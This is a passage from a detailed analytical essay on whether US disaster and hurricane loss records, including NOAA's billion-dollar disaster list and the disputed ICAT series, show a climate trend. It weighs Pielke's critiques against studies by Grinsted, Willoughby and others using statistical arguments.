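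Property exposed to hail and wildfire may have grown faster than GDP. Building costs also rose much faster than consumer prices after 2020, which pushed more disasters over the threshold. More complete counting, more vulnerable buildings or worse weather probably also contributed.

### Is the list a sound account of costs?

In *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”* (2024), Pielke assessed NOAA's list against the agency's own standards for information quality. His main complaint is that no outsider can reproduce it. NOAA named its sources in general but didn't say which it had used for each disaster. Between the December 2022 and July 2023 versions, NOAA added ten past disasters and removed three without explanation. An inflation update should raise every cost by the same percentage, but most rose by 4.5–6 percent, nine rose by 6.6 to 145 percent, and one fell by about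 75 percent.

Pielke also found that the number of disasters costing $1–2 billion was fairly constant from 1980 to 2007 and rose sharply from 2008. Exposure grows too gradually to cause such a jump, and he suspects a change in accounting. A run of bad weather could also have caused it, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without the underlying data.

Hurricane Idalia in 2023 shows how much loss estimates can depend on the accounting. Official insured losses came to about $310 million by mid-November. The National Hurricane Center's old rule of doubling the insured loss gives about $620 million, too little for NOAA's list of billion-dollar disasters. NOAA's own estimate was $3.6 billion. It included flood damage, crops and business interruption, so it should be more than twice the insured loss, but the fact that it is about 12 times as large still needs an explanation.

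Pielke's comparison of nine hurricanes is less persuasive. The list gives a higher cost than the inflation-adjusted Hurricane Center estimate for eight of them, with the largest gap for Harvey. But he uses the old, lower estimates for Katrina and Harvey, and with the Center's current figures those two gaps almost disappear. This agreement doesn't confirm the list, because the current figures come from the same NOAA office that compiled it. The comparison also shows no clear drift over time. The listed costs average 134 percent of the Hurricane Center's for the five storms before 2000 and 146 percent for the four since, a small difference given how much the ratio varies from storm to storm.

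The journalist Revkin asked NOAA and Smith to respond. Smith wrote that the paper contained "several misunderstandings" and that NOAA was considering a reply in the same journal. In a statement that mainly addressed an earlier draft, NOAA said that the list drew on two decades of research and that the agency had a formal process for handling correction requests. NOAA was also working to add smaller disasters and data on exposure and vulnerability. Neither response dealt with Pielke's individual examples.

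Climate Central offers a more specific defence, noting that NOAA reviewed the method with economists in 2012. The following year, Smith and Richard Katz found that the method understated average losses by about 10–15 percent, and NOAA then revised its estimates for all the events. NOAA also compared its estimates for the 28 disasters it listed for 2023 with those from other sources, including Munich Re, Aon and Gallagher Re. Its estimates were lower for 12 disasters and within the range of the others for 16. Idalia was among the 28, so NOAA's estimate for it can't have been above that range, although the other firms may also have relied on early estimates that later claims didn't support.

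The list therefore seems a reasonable guide to what recent disasters cost. It is much less reliable for comparing decades, because a check on 2023 can't show whether NOAA counted damage the same way in 1985. Climate Central withholds exact costs for individual states because some of the insurance data are proprietary. Proprietary data are a fair reason to keep some inputs private, but not to add and remove disasters without a public record.

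### Does the list show a climate effect?

Even perfectly measured costs wouldn't show whether the weather had become worse. The list puts Hurricane Andrew at $58.9 billion in 2023 dollars, while Pielke gives a loss of $119.9 billion when normalized to 2023. Understating old disasters this much makes recent ones look worse. Smith and Katz themselves wrote in 2013 that the upward trends are "greatly diminished when applied to data normalized for exposure".

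Officials nonetheless cited the list as evidence of climate change, including in the 2023 National Climate Assessment. Pielke calls the reasoning circular, because NOAA presented climate change as a cause of the rising count and also treated the rise as a sign of it.

NOAA attributed the increase partly to climate change and partly to growing population and wealth, building in risky places and weak building codes. This explanation may well be right, but NOAA never estimated how much each cause contributed. Climate Central (2025) wrote in July that the data "tell a clear story about the rise in climate-related disasters", but it gives more weight to exposure and vulnerability in its account of the method.

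Pielke goes too far in the other direction when he attributes the upward trend to population and wealth and "not climate trends", since a list that can't reveal a climate effect can't rule one out.

One of Pielke's charts is also misleading. It shows the average loss per listed disaster, as a share of GDP, falling by about 80 percent since 1980. Much of this fall would occur even if hazard and vulnerability never changed. As exposure grows, the disasters already listed become costlier, but smaller ones pass the $1 billion threshold and pull the average down. With a Pareto tail, the two effects cancel exactly and the average loss stays constant in real terms. Real GDP roughly tripled between 1980 and 2022, so the average as a share of GDP would fall by about two thirds. Pielke acknowledges that the added small disasters contributed to the decline.

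Total losses as a share of GDP don't have this flaw. Pielke finds no increase in them between 1990 and 2019, using a different database. But he seems clearly right that weather records, not losses, should settle the question.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use only recent years, as EM-DAT recommends. This removes the worst reporting gaps but leaves few years in which to find a trend. If large disasters occur four times a year on average, chance alone can produce an apparent trend of up to 2.7 percent a year over 25 years, at the usual 95 percent level, which is enough to nearly double their frequency. Starting the US hurricane record in 1940 would also remove the Miami hurricane of 1926 and both Galveston hurricanes, which an insurer needs to estimate the rarest, largest losses. Restricting the period also doesn't correct for growing exposure.

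Researchers can use a longer period by raising the threshold, because very large disasters rarely go unreported. According to *Incompleteness of natural disaster data*, EM-DAT's records of disasters with over 1,000 deaths are mostly complete since 1900 for earthquakes, since the 1930s for storms and since the 1950s for floods. But so few events remain that one bad year can change the result. A threshold in deaths also mixes hazard with vulnerability, since better warnings reduce the number of floods that kill over 1,000 people even if floods are as severe as before.

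A higher threshold doesn't correct for exposure growth if it stays fixed. In the ten-storm example, the number of recorded storms costing at least $2 billion rises from two to five, a slightly larger percentage increase than for storms over $1 billion.

Normalizing losses before counting disasters corrects for exposure, but it requires records of disasters below the threshold. Suppose a hailstorm in 1985 cost $400 million in today's prices and exposure there has since tripled. It would cost $1.2 billion now and belongs in a normalized count, but it isn't on the billion-dollar list. Normalizing only the listed disasters would make the old ones costlier without adding any, so the count would show the same rise over time. Climate Central planned to extend the list down to $100 million, with work scheduled for spring 2026. That would be low enough for places where exposure has grown up to tenfold,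 provided the smaller disasters of the 1980s were recorded.

With the existing list, a researcher can instead raise the threshold in proportion to exposure, for example from $1 billion in 1980 to $3 billion in 2022. In the ten-storm example, doubling the threshold when exposure doubles lowers the final count from seven to five, the same as before exposure doubled. Raising the threshold discards many recent disasters, and a national growth rate will be wrong for places that grew much faster or slower than the country. It also doesn't correct for better reporting and fuller counting.

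Estimating the missing events keeps the whole record and can correct loss totals as well as event counts. But the result depends on an assumed ratio of small to large disasters, as it did for the European floods. If the true ratio has shifted, the estimated events will hide part of the change the researcher wanted to measure.

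## The case that normalized US hurricane losses show no climate trend

Hurricane damage in the United States has grown enormously since 1900, even after adjustment for inflation. Roger Pielke Jr. and his co-authors argue that coastal growth explains the increase. If hurricanes themselves had become more destructive, they reason, normalized losses would have risen too, and they haven't. The argument depends on five premises:

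1. The base losses measure the same kind of damage throughout the record.
2. The growth factors capture how much more property now stands in each storm's path.
3. Buildings have not become so much stronger or weaker that the change distorts the trend.
4. Normalized losses show no trend.
5. The record could reveal a trend of the size in question if there were one.

The fifth premise is much the weakest, because losses vary so widely from year to year that even a large trend could go unnoticed.

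### What the studies found

In *Continental United States Hurricane Landfall Frequency and Associated Damage*, Klotzbach, Bowen and colleagues (2018) used a t-test at the 5 percent level to check for a trend in yearly damage from 1900 to 2017. Damage adjusted only for inflation rose significantly, but normalized damage did not. They took their losses from the ICAT series, which Pielke, a co-author of the paper, has since criticized. The 2018 update of the standard methods reached the same conclusion with its own loss data, and earlier editions had found no increase in shorter records.

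| Study | Storm years | Reference year | Average normalized damage per year | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pielke and Landsea | 1925–1995 | 1995 | $4.8 billion | No increase |
| Pielke, Gratz and colleagues | 1900–2005 | 2005 | $10–11 billion | No increase |
| 2018 update | 1900–2017 | 2018 | $16.7 billion | Not significant |
| Klotzbach and colleagues | 1900–2017 | 2017 | Not given | Not significant |

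These results are less independent than they look, because Pielke wrote or co-wrote all four studies and they draw largely on the same damage reports. Pielke (2010), in *Normalized US Hurricane Losses 1900*, points out that other researchers have replicated the finding, although some studies using different methods find a rise.

Normalized losses varied widely from decade to decade, even without a long-term trend. Pielke, Gratz and colleagues found that the 1970s and 1980s each contributed only about 5 percent of all normalized damage since 1900. The costliest ten years were 1926–1935, followed by 1996–2005. The Miami hurricane caused 70 percent of the damage in the first period, and Katrina caused about 40 percent in the second. Because damage was so low in the 1970s and 1980s, a trend line that starts in the 1970s will slope upwards much more steeply than one that starts in 1900.

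When Pielke added the 2022 season, including a preliminary loss for Hurricane Ian, the trend since 1900 changed sign for the first time since he had begun tracking it. A very large loss in the final year pulls a fitted line upwards, so the slope must have gone from slightly negative to slightly positive. If Ian cost $113 billion, as Muller and colleagues estimate, and an average year costs about $20 billion, Ian alone moved the slope by about a third of its standard error. That is enough to change the sign of a slope near zero, but neither the earlier negative slope nor the new positive one is evidence that hurricanes have become milder or worse.

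### Are the normalized losses comparable over time?

There is no consistent record of US hurricane damage going back to 1900. The 2018 update combined figures from the National Hurricane Center, *Monthly Weather Review* and, for 2015–2017, the reinsurance firms Swiss Re and Aon Benfield. It did not use the newer federal estimates because the government had changed how it collects the data.

One objection is that this understates losses from recent storms. Using the Hurricane Center's current best estimates for Katrina, Harvey and Irma would increase the slope by about 0.3 percent of the average annual loss per year, or roughly 0.6 standard errors. These three changes alone would not make a flat trend significant, but they would shift it more than Ian did.

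Pielke, Gratz and colleagues also tested for reporting bias. If agencies had gradually counted more of each storm's damage, the normalized loss from hurricanes of a given category should have risen over time, and they found no such trend. This is useful evidence against reporting bias, but fuller counting and stronger buildings could have offset each other.

The growth factors are also hard to check. *Increased Hurricane Losses Due to More People, Wealth Along Coastlines* (2008), NOAA's press release on the published study, cites the agreement between the population and housing methods. But both methods use the same national wealth figures, so their agreement can't rule out a steady error in the estimated growth of coastal wealth. Such an error could hide a real increase in normalized losses or create a false one.

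Correcting some likely errors would strengthen the case for no increase. Pielke, Gratz and colleagues point out that their method assumes the same demand surge at all times, which may make the normalized loss for the Miami hurricane too low. Adjusting for this would raise the early losses and tilt the trend downwards.

Ignoring stronger buildings has the opposite effect. Pielke, Gratz and colleagues cite evidence presented to Florida's legislature in 2001 that strict building codes could reduce losses by over 40 percent. They thought the codes were too recent to have had much effect on total losses. That was reasonable in 2006, but it becomes less so each year as new houses replace old ones.

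The 2018 update doesn't measure each of these biases. It uses storm records to show that they either don't exist or, more likely, cancel out.

### The landfall check

If normalization has removed the effect of coastal growth, any trend left in the losses should reflect a trend in the storms. Pielke (2014), in *Normalized US Hurricane Losses 1900-2013*, argues that US hurricanes have become neither more frequent nor more intense, so there is no reason to expect normalized losses to rise.

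Klotzbach and colleagues tested this with the government's record of landfalls from 1900 to 2017. They counted a storm's second landfall separately only if the storm had crossed at least 100 miles of open ocean since the first. They found no significant trend in landfalls of hurricanes or of major hurricanes, which have sustained winds of at least 96 knots and cause more than 80 percent of normalized damage. The 2018 update found that losses and landfalls also had similar trends when measured from various later starting years. Pielke's *Climate Journalism Done Right* (2024) extended the landfall series to October 2024.

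Pielke also argues that normalized losses reflect known swings in the climate. In the data that Klotzbach and colleagues used, 37 years had more than $10 billion in normalized damage, and only four of those were El Niño years. If El Niño had no effect, about nine would be expected, because 29 of the 118 years in the record were El Niño years.

This shows that the losses contain information about storms, but it is a weak test for slow biases. El Niño years are scattered throughout the record, so a gradual change in buildings or reporting affects them about as much as other years. The same change would distort a comparison between 1920 and 2010.

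### Do the losses add any evidence?

Checking normalized losses against the landfall record is a sensible test of a normalization, but the conclusion about hurricanes then comes from the landfall record, and the losses add little evidence about the climate. When neither losses nor landfalls show a trend, researchers infer that the normalization is unbiased. If losses had risen while landfalls stayed flat, by the same reasoning they would have attributed the rise to a bias in the normalization.

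The 2018 update largely accepts this and advises researchers to look for climate trends in climate data. But then normalized losses can't independently confirm that hurricanes haven't changed.

Losses could still provide evidence of changes that a count of landfalls misses. Sandy came ashore in 2012 with only category 1 winds, but it ranks sixth in the 2018 update, at about $73 billion. The median category 1 landfall cost $287 million. Damage depends on a storm's size, rainfall and surge as well as its wind speed, and warming could increase rainfall and raise sea levels without bringing more major hurricanes ashore. Normalized losses would then rise and fail the landfall check, and a researcher who trusted the check might wrongly dismiss the rise as bias.

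### How large a trend could go unnoticed?

A simple calculation gives the sensitivity of these tests. Suppose yearly values vary independently around a straight line, with a standard deviation of *c* times their average. The standard error of the total change over *n* years, as a share of the average, is then approximately

*c* × √(12 / *n*)

The yearly losses in the 2018 update have a standard deviation about twice their average, so *c* is about 2. Over 118 years, the standard error of the total change is 64 percent of the average annual loss. For the trend to be significant at the 5 percent level, the fitted line must rise by about 1.96 times this amount, or 125 percent of the average. That means rising from 0.375 to 1.625 times the average, more than a fourfold increase.

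The table compares this with the two landfall records, assuming that hurricanes arrive independently at random:

| Record, 1900–2017 | Average per year | Value of *c* | Smallest significant rise | Chance of detecting a true doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane landfalls | 1.75 | 0.76 | 1.6 times | 79% |
| Major hurricane landfalls | 0.59 | 1.3 | 2.4 times | 36% |
| Normalized damage | $16.7 billion | 2 | 4.3 times | 18% |

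Even if hurricanes had become twice as damaging over the period, the test would probably have found no significant trend in losses. The fifth premise therefore fails for any change of plausible size. Counting all landfalls is a much more sensitive test, but it includes many weak storms that do little damage.

These figures are approximate because hurricane losses are highly skewed. Taking logarithms would reduce the influence of the largest losses, but 25 of the 118 years had no losses, and zero has no logarithm. Klotzbach and colleagues also treated each year as independent, although damage in one year had a correlation of 0.22 with damage in the next. Allowing for this correlation would increase the standard error by about a quarter and make a trend even harder to detect.

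The low sensitivity doesn't undermine the claim that coastal growth is the main reason for rising losses. Willoughby estimates that inflation-adjusted damage rose more than 200-fold. Even if hurricanes had become four times as damaging, other causes would have to account for a 50-fold increase.

### How long would a climate signal take to emerge?

In 2011, Ryan Crompton, John McAneney and Pielke estimated how long projected changes in hurricanes would take to become detectable in US losses. Pielke describes the method in *It's Later Than You Think*. They started from projections in which the strongest Atlantic hurricanes, categories 4 and 5, became 81 percent more frequent by 2100 while weaker ones became rarer. Together, these changes would raise potential US damage by about 30 percent. They then simulated future losses by combining the projected storms with the normalized losses from past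 hurricanes.

The signal took 260 years to emerge under the average of 18 climate models. Estimates based on individual models ranged from 120 to 550 years, and two of the four models projected a decrease in damage.

The formula above gives similar results. A 30 percent change spread over 80 years is about 0.4 percent of the average loss per year. With *c* = 2, the accumulated change would take about 210 years to reach 1.645 standard errors, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. For the smallest projected change, a 9 percent decrease in damage, the formula gives about 470 years, compared with the published 550. The long waiting times therefore result mainly from the variability of the losses rather than from a peculiarity of the simulations.

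Emanuel (2011), in *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage*, objected that the earlier study assumed landfalls would change in proportion to all Atlantic storms and ignored changes in strength within each category. He simulated 5,000 US landfalls for each of four climate models, under late twentieth-century conditions and those projected for 2081–2100. He then applied the winds to a database of insured property and used the results to build 1,000 possible histories of damage in a gradually warming climate.

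| Climate model | Change in damage | Time to emerge |
|---|---|---|
| GFDL | Increase | 40 years |
| CNRM | Increase | 113 years |
| ECHAM5 | Increase | 170 years |
| MIROC | Slight decrease | More than 200 years |

Emanuel counted a signal as having emerged once fewer than 5 percent of the simulated histories had a downward trend. Even then, a researcher with only one real history would have only about a 50 percent chance of detecting the signal, because the average slope is just large enough to be significant in a one-sided test.

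Emanuel's estimates of when a climate signal would emerge could be too early or too late. He treated all the property in each of 100 coastal zones as if it stood at a single point, which makes damage more erratic than it should be and delays emergence. But he also assumed that researchers could correct perfectly for growth in exposure, and he left out natural variations lasting several decades, both of which make the signal emerge sooner. He considered only wind damage, so any signal from flooding or sea-level rise would be additional.

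Pielke concludes from the two studies that even very large changes in hurricanes should not be detectable in losses by 2094. This holds for three of Emanuel's four models, but in the GFDL model the signal emerges around 2040. More importantly, a long delay before detection weakens the no-trend finding as evidence. If a real change would take a century or more to appear in losses, the record so far should show no trend whether or not the change has begun.

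Emanuel, by contrast, argued that an insurer or government planning for the next few decades should consider how warming shifts the odds of damage, even though nobody could yet confirm that shift from a single history of losses. In his simulations, the range of likely damage in a warming climate became noticeably different from the range in a stable climate in as little as 25 years.

### Sandy and the difference between no trend and no effect

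Climate change can add substantially to the damage from an individual storm without producing a visible trend in normalized losses. Muller and colleagues cite Strauss and colleagues (2021), who modelled Hurricane Sandy's flooding with and without human-caused sea-level rise. Strauss and colleagues attributed about $8 billion (range roughly $5–14 billion) of the storm's more than $60 billion in damage to the higher sea level.

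This is about 13 percent of the damage, or $9.5 billion of Sandy's normalized loss in the 2018 update. Removing it would change the slope of normalized losses since 1900 by only about 4 percent of its standard error. The landfall check can't detect the effect of sea level rise either, because a higher sea level increases damage without making hurricanes more frequent or their winds stronger.

The Sandy estimate depends on a flood model and doesn't address whether warming made such a storm more likely. But it avoids the main weakness of a trend test, because it doesn't require the damage reports or buildings of 1926 to be comparable with those of 2012. Pielke concedes that a signal can exist without being detectable, and says decision-makers must judge whether such a signal matters in practice.

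Human influence on the climate also does not necessarily produce a steady trend in damage. Klotzbach and colleagues found that median normalized damage was about nine times as high in warm phases of the Atlantic as in cool ones, such as 1970–1994. Scientists disagree about what causes these phases. Emanuel attributes them mostly to greenhouse gases and aerosols, fine particles that come partly from air pollution. If pollution cooled the Atlantic for a few decades before greenhouse warming outweighed that cooling, emissions could have reduced hurricane damage and then increased it, with little overall trend since 1900.

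### What the IPCC says

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, only partly supports the no-trend case. In its sixth assessment, published in 2021, the IPCC considers the record of US hurricane landfalls since 1900 reliable and finds no trend in their frequency. It also cites a study in which Grinsted and colleagues found an increase in normalized US damage.

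Laurens Bouwer, who has worked on several IPCC reports, told the *Washington Post* in 2024 that disaster losses show "an overwhelming signal of more people in risky places". He said this signal obscures other influences on the losses, which leaves open the possibility that climate change is one of them.

Pielke goes further, inferring from the sixth assessment's projections that there should be no signal in tropical cyclones today, detectable or not. With 2°C of global warming, the share of tropical cyclones reaching category 4 or 5 rises by 13 percent, but the total number of cyclones falls by 14 percent, so the number of very strong ones barely changes. His inference goes too far, because the projection is a global median and could conceal an increase in the Atlantic. The projection also covers only the number of very strong storms, not their rainfall or the sea level beneath them.

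## The studies that find a rising trend, and the dispute over their data

Two research groups find that US hurricane damage has risen even after normalization. In 2019, Aslak Grinsted and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen reported that the most damaging hurricanes had become about three times as frequent over a century. In 2024, Hugh Willoughby and colleagues reported that normalized damage had grown by about 1 percent a year since 1900. Both groups used loss data from the ICAT series. Pielke, who helped create the series, now calls it fake and wants journals to retract the papers that rely on it. His main criticism is sound, but the flaw he identified is probably too small to explain the whole rise.

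### Turning a loss into an area

Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Christensen (2019), in *Normalized US hurricane damage estimates using area of total destruction, 1900−2018*, replaced the normalized loss with an *area of total destruction*. This is the amount of land that a storm would have to destroy completely to cause the reported damage:

area of total destruction = area of the region × base loss / wealth in the region

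EcoWatch's *Most Destructive Hurricanes Now 3x More Frequent* gives the example of Hurricane Irma in 2017. The damage came to about 23 percent of the wealth in a region of 10,000 square kilometres with 1.1 million people, so Irma's area of total destruction was 2,300 square kilometres.

The area of total destruction, like Neumayer and Barthel's ratio of actual to potential loss, needs no price index or reference year, but it depends less on the size of the region. If an evenly settled region is doubled in size, the share of wealth lost halves, while the area of total destruction stays the same.

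Two storms that destroy the same share of the wealth in equally large regions are assigned the same area, even if one hits Miami and the other a thinly settled part of Texas, but their normalized losses would differ. Whether a hurricane hits a city is mostly luck, so removing the effect of that luck should make a change in the storms easier to see. But the improvement seems modest. According to a summary of the paper quoted in *Yes, Hurricanes are Getting Stronger* (2019), the new record has less variance than earlier ones, but its correlation with wind speed and pressure is only "marginally better".

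TribLive's *The Most Destructive Hurricanes Are Hitting U.S. More Often* wrongly describes the area of total destruction as based on a hurricane's size and strength, not its cost. The area is calculated from the cost, so any error in the base loss produces the same percentage error in the area. Using the 2018 update's base loss for Irma of $35 billion, instead of $50 billion, reduces the area to about 1,600 square kilometres.

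Like normalization, the measure doesn't correct for changes in where people build or how strong the buildings are. Even with no change in hurricanes, building in riskier places would enlarge the area of total destruction, and stronger buildings would shrink it.

### Counting the most damaging storms

Grinsted and colleagues then counted how often storms exceeded successive levels of damage. At each level they used Poisson regression, which models the expected number of storms in year *t* as

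e^(*a* + *bt*)

where *b* is the yearly growth rate. The increase was greatest for the most damaging storms. According to TribLive, the top tenth of the 247 storms, those above 467 square miles (about 1,210 square kilometres), became 3.3 times as frequent over a century. This means that *b* is about 1.2 percent a year. With about 25 storms in the group, the fitted frequency rises from one every ten years in 1900 to one every two and a half years in 2017.

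With so few storms, the estimate is imprecise. The standard error of *b* is about 0.6 percentage points, so the 95 percent range runs from roughly no change to an elevenfold rise per century.

Grinsted avoided an ordinary least-squares trend line because losses are so skewed. In *Trends in normalized US hurricane damages* (2015), Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Madsen had already called least squares "simply an inappropriate tool" for this reason. In the 2018 update, for example, 1926, the year of the Miami hurricane, by itself lowers the fitted change between 1900 and 2017 by nearly 40 percent of the average annual loss. A count of storms above a high threshold gives the Miami hurricane the same weight as any other storm above that threshold.

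Counting only the largest storms also reduces the problem of missing reports, since small storms are the ones most often missing. In an earlier exchange, described by Pielke (2013), Grinsted claimed to see a marked increase in the number of damaging storms in Pielke's normalized data. Better reporting could easily explain an increase in the total number of damaging storms, but it is a much weaker explanation for an increase in the largest ones.

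Grinsted told reporters that climate models predict exactly this pattern, in which the most damaging storms increase the most. But a change in accounting can also produce it, so the pattern alone isn't enough to tell whether the storms changed. If agencies began to report 30 percent more damage for every storm, then under the lognormal distribution that describes the ICAT series, about 9 percent more storms would exceed $1 billion, but 30 percent more would exceed $100 billion.

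### Growth in five-year totals

Willoughby and colleagues used ordinary normalized losses from the ICAT series, which they extended to 2022. They totaled the damage in each five-year period and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the totals, so the slope corresponds to a constant percentage growth rate. The record never goes more than three years without damage, so every five-year total is above zero and has a logarithm.

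The fitted growth in normalized damage is 1.06 percent a year, or a factor of 3.6 over 122 years. Before normalization, damage grew by 9.19 percent a year, 2.74 percentage points faster than US GDP. Normalization removes about 1.7 points of that difference, mostly by adjusting for people moving to places that hurricanes hit. Florida's population grew about 40-fold between 1900 and 2020, while the country's grew about fourfold.

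The growth rate stays near 1 percent a year if the calculation starts in 1910, 1920, 1930 or 1940, or if it ends in 2017. Its statistical significance is less stable. With data only through 2021, the growth rate was 0.94 percent a year with a p-value of 0.092. Adding the 2022 season, which included Hurricane Ian, lowered the p-value to 0.059.

Taking logarithms reduces the influence of very large losses but gives more weight to very quiet periods. A period with a tenth of the usual damage affects the trend line as strongly as one with ten times the usual damage. The three least destructive periods all fall between 1903 and 1924, when reporting was poor. If half of the damage in 1910–14 went unreported, correcting that total alone would lower the growth rate to about 0.95 percent. The total for the last period is also too low because it covers only three seasons, and scaling it up to five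 years would raise the growth rate to about 1.15 percent.

Willoughby and colleagues interpret the p-value of 0.059 as a 1 in 17 probability that the growth is due to chance, which is a common mistake. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no trend. Calculating the probability that there is no trend also requires an assumption about how likely a trend was before seeing the data.

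Suppose researchers test 200 such records, half of which contain a real trend. About 6 of the 100 records without a trend will reach a p-value of 0.059 or lower by chance. If losses are so erratic that the test detects only 25 of the 100 real trends, it will report about 31 trends in total, of which about 1 in 5 will be false. The proportion of false trends is higher if real trends are rarer or the test is less sensitive.

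The range of plausible growth rates is more informative than the p-value. A p-value of about 0.06 implies a standard error of roughly 0.54 percentage points, so the 95 percent range runs from just below zero to about 2.2 percent a year. The data are compatible with anything from no change since 1900 to a more than tenfold increase.

### Ten of the twenty costliest storms since 2000

Willoughby and colleagues also ranked the storms by normalized loss. Ten of the 20 costliest struck from 2000 to 2022. If the annual rate had been constant since 1900, only 3.7 would be expected in that period, and the probability of ten or more would be 0.002. The results are similar for the top 15, 25, 30 and 40 storms, but not for the top 10, four of which came after 2000 (p = 0.099).

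A constant rate is a poor comparison, however, because the Atlantic's multidecadal cycle was in its warm, more damaging phase throughout 2000–2022. Of the 20 costliest storms, eight struck during the twentieth century's 44 warm years and two during its 56 cool years. The cycle could easily cause a test to reject a constant rate even if hurricanes had no long-term trend.

Willoughby and colleagues therefore compare the warm phases with each other. They find that the 20 costliest storms were about 2.4 times as frequent after 2000 as in the warm years of the twentieth century, and they call the increase statistically significant. But their p-value of 0.002 comes from the test against a constant rate rather than from this comparison. If the 18 storms that struck in warm years had been equally likely in each of those 67 years, the chance of ten or more striking after 2000 would be about 5 percent.

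This probability depends on the dividing year. The warm phase began in 1995, and very costly storms became common in 2004, so Willoughby and colleagues chose 2000 as a compromise. They report that the choice makes little difference to their own test, but it matters for the comparison between warm phases. If none of the 20 storms struck between 1995 and 2003, dividing at 1995 gives a probability of 17 percent, and dividing at 2004 gives about 1 percent. The second figure is less trustworthy because a researcher who chooses the dividing year by looking for when the damage began will tend to find an increase after it.

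These calculations also treat the storms as independent. In each of three years since 2000, two of the 20 costliest storms struck. If the conditions that favour one such storm also favour another, ten storms provide less information than ten independent ones would, and all of these probabilities are too low.

Eight of the ten storms since 2000 struck the Gulf of Mexico, while seven of the eight in the earlier warm years struck Florida or the Atlantic seaboard. The warm phases therefore differ in both the number of storms and where they struck, and nobody knows how much of this is due to chance.

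The cycle also affects the growth rate, because the record has a cool phase near its start and ends in a warm one. Normalized damage averaged $26 billion a year in the warm phases of the twentieth century and $10 billion in the cool ones. Even if nothing else had changed, a line fitted to a record with this pattern would rise by about 0.35 percent a year, a third of the reported growth.

### Where the ICAT series came from

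Pielke (2024), in *We Found an Excel File Online*, traces the series to an online tool that he and a former student built with the insurer ICAT in the late 2000s to compare approaching storms with past ones. At first the tool used the losses from the 2008 update of the Pielke-Landsea method unchanged. After the company was sold, he lost touch with the people who maintained the tool. By the time it went offline, around 2017, they had changed its data in ways nobody documented.

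The most important change was to replace the losses from 1980 onward with figures from the US government's list of billion-dollar disasters. Those figures include payments from the federal flood insurance program, which began in 1968 and expanded gradually, so they include a larger share of the damage from recent storms than from older ones.

Pielke compared the total base losses in the ICAT series with the National Hurricane Center's totals. The ICAT total was 112 percent of the official one for 1900–1979 and 141 percent for 1980–2017. He also counted 247 loss estimates in the ICAT series and 197 in the official record, and could not trace the origin of the 50 extra estimates.

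This is strong evidence that the series is inconsistent over time. "Fake" seems too strong, since most of the losses come from identifiable sources, and Pielke himself says that most individual estimates before 1980 match the official ones. For Katrina, Harvey and Irma, the ICAT figures match the Hurricane Center's current best estimates, while Pielke's "official" record has the older, lower ones.

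The record that Muller and colleagues compiled also changes sources in 1980, but they document the source for each storm and, because of the change, chose not to fit a trend.

### How much of the trend comes from joining the sources

Pielke says that the join "fully explains the resulting trend". This can be checked with a short calculation. Suppose that the last part of a record makes up a fraction *f* of its length and overstates losses by a constant factor *k*, and that nothing else changes. A line fitted to the logarithms then rises over the whole record by

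6 × *f* × (1 − *f*) × ln *k*

Nine of the 25 five-year periods start in 1980 or later, so *f* is 0.36. Dividing the two ratios, 141 by 112, gives a relative overstatement of 26 percent. The formula gives a rise of 0.32, or about 0.25 percent a year over 125 years.

Other estimates of the overstatement are somewhat larger. In a letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which published the Grinsted paper, Pielke put the bias at about 33 percent for storms after 1980 relative to those before 1940. Another possible estimate is the full 41 percent, which assumes that the excess before 1980 comes from small storms that hardly affect the normalized totals.

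| Overstatement of losses since 1980 | Growth created by the join | Share of the reported 1.06% |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.25% a year | 24% |
| 33% | 0.32% a year | 30% |
| 41% | 0.38% a year | 36% |

The losses since 1980 would have to be about 2.6 times too high to create the whole trend. If the overstatement is greatest in the most recent years, as the Harvey figures suggest, its effect could be somewhat larger than in the table, but it is unlikely to be three times larger.

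The join and the Atlantic cycle together account for about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points of the annual growth. The remaining growth of 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year is smaller than its standard error, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is real, it would make hurricanes 1.5 to 1.75 times as damaging over 122 years.

The same overstatement affects the count of the most damaging storms. With the Pareto exponent of 1.43 fitted to the costliest storms, inflating losses by 26 to 41 percent makes storms above a high threshold appear 40 to 60 percent more frequent after 1980. In a Poisson regression on the whole record, this would appear as an increase by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7 per century. Dividing the 3.3-fold rise that Grinsted and colleagues reported by this factor leaves roughly a doubling, and 25 storms are too few to establish a rise of that size. This is only a rough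 guide, because the exponent for areas of total destruction may differ from the one for dollar losses.

### How the journal and the researchers answered

PNAS did not publish Pielke's 2019 letter. By his account, one reviewer replied that the newer federal figures were much more accurate for economic effects but "harder to compare with the older figures". The reviewer thus conceded the point that matters for a trend, since measuring one requires comparing older and newer figures. Another reviewer said that Grinsted and colleagues had also tested their result on the 2018 update's losses and on the federal figures alone.

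In February 2024, after looking into the history of the series, Pielke asked the journal to retract the paper. According to Sapir's *The Roots of Public Mistrust* (2024), the journal answered in July that "no public action is warranted". Pielke writes in *A THB Follow Up* that the journal relied on the reviews of his 2019 letter and did not examine the dataset. A reviewer again argued that the tests on other data showed the paper's conclusions did not depend on the ICAT series. Kerry Emanuel, who had edited the paper, told Pielke that he agreed with the decision. Grinsted and his co-authors seem not to have publicly answered the charge about the join.

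Pielke dismisses the tests on other data because the ICAT series is itself a combination of those two sources. This objection is weaker than he suggests, because a trend that came entirely from joining the sources should disappear when researchers analyse either one separately. The federal figures start only in 1980, so the important test uses the 2018 update, which covers the whole period without the change of source in 1980. But the update contains most of the same storms as the ICAT series, so a rise in it would not independently confirm the trend. The journal could have settled much of the dispute by publishing the size and uncertainty of the trend in each dataset.

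Pielke renewed the call for retractions in *Do Not Use the ICAT Hurricane Loss "Dataset"* (2024) and extended it to the work of Willoughby and colleagues. Willoughby and colleagues responded in *Reply to Pielke (2025)* that he had once recommended the series. They also criticized the 2018 update for its low losses from recent storms and for its 39 assigned losses. Those assigned losses are too small to have much effect on a trend in totals.

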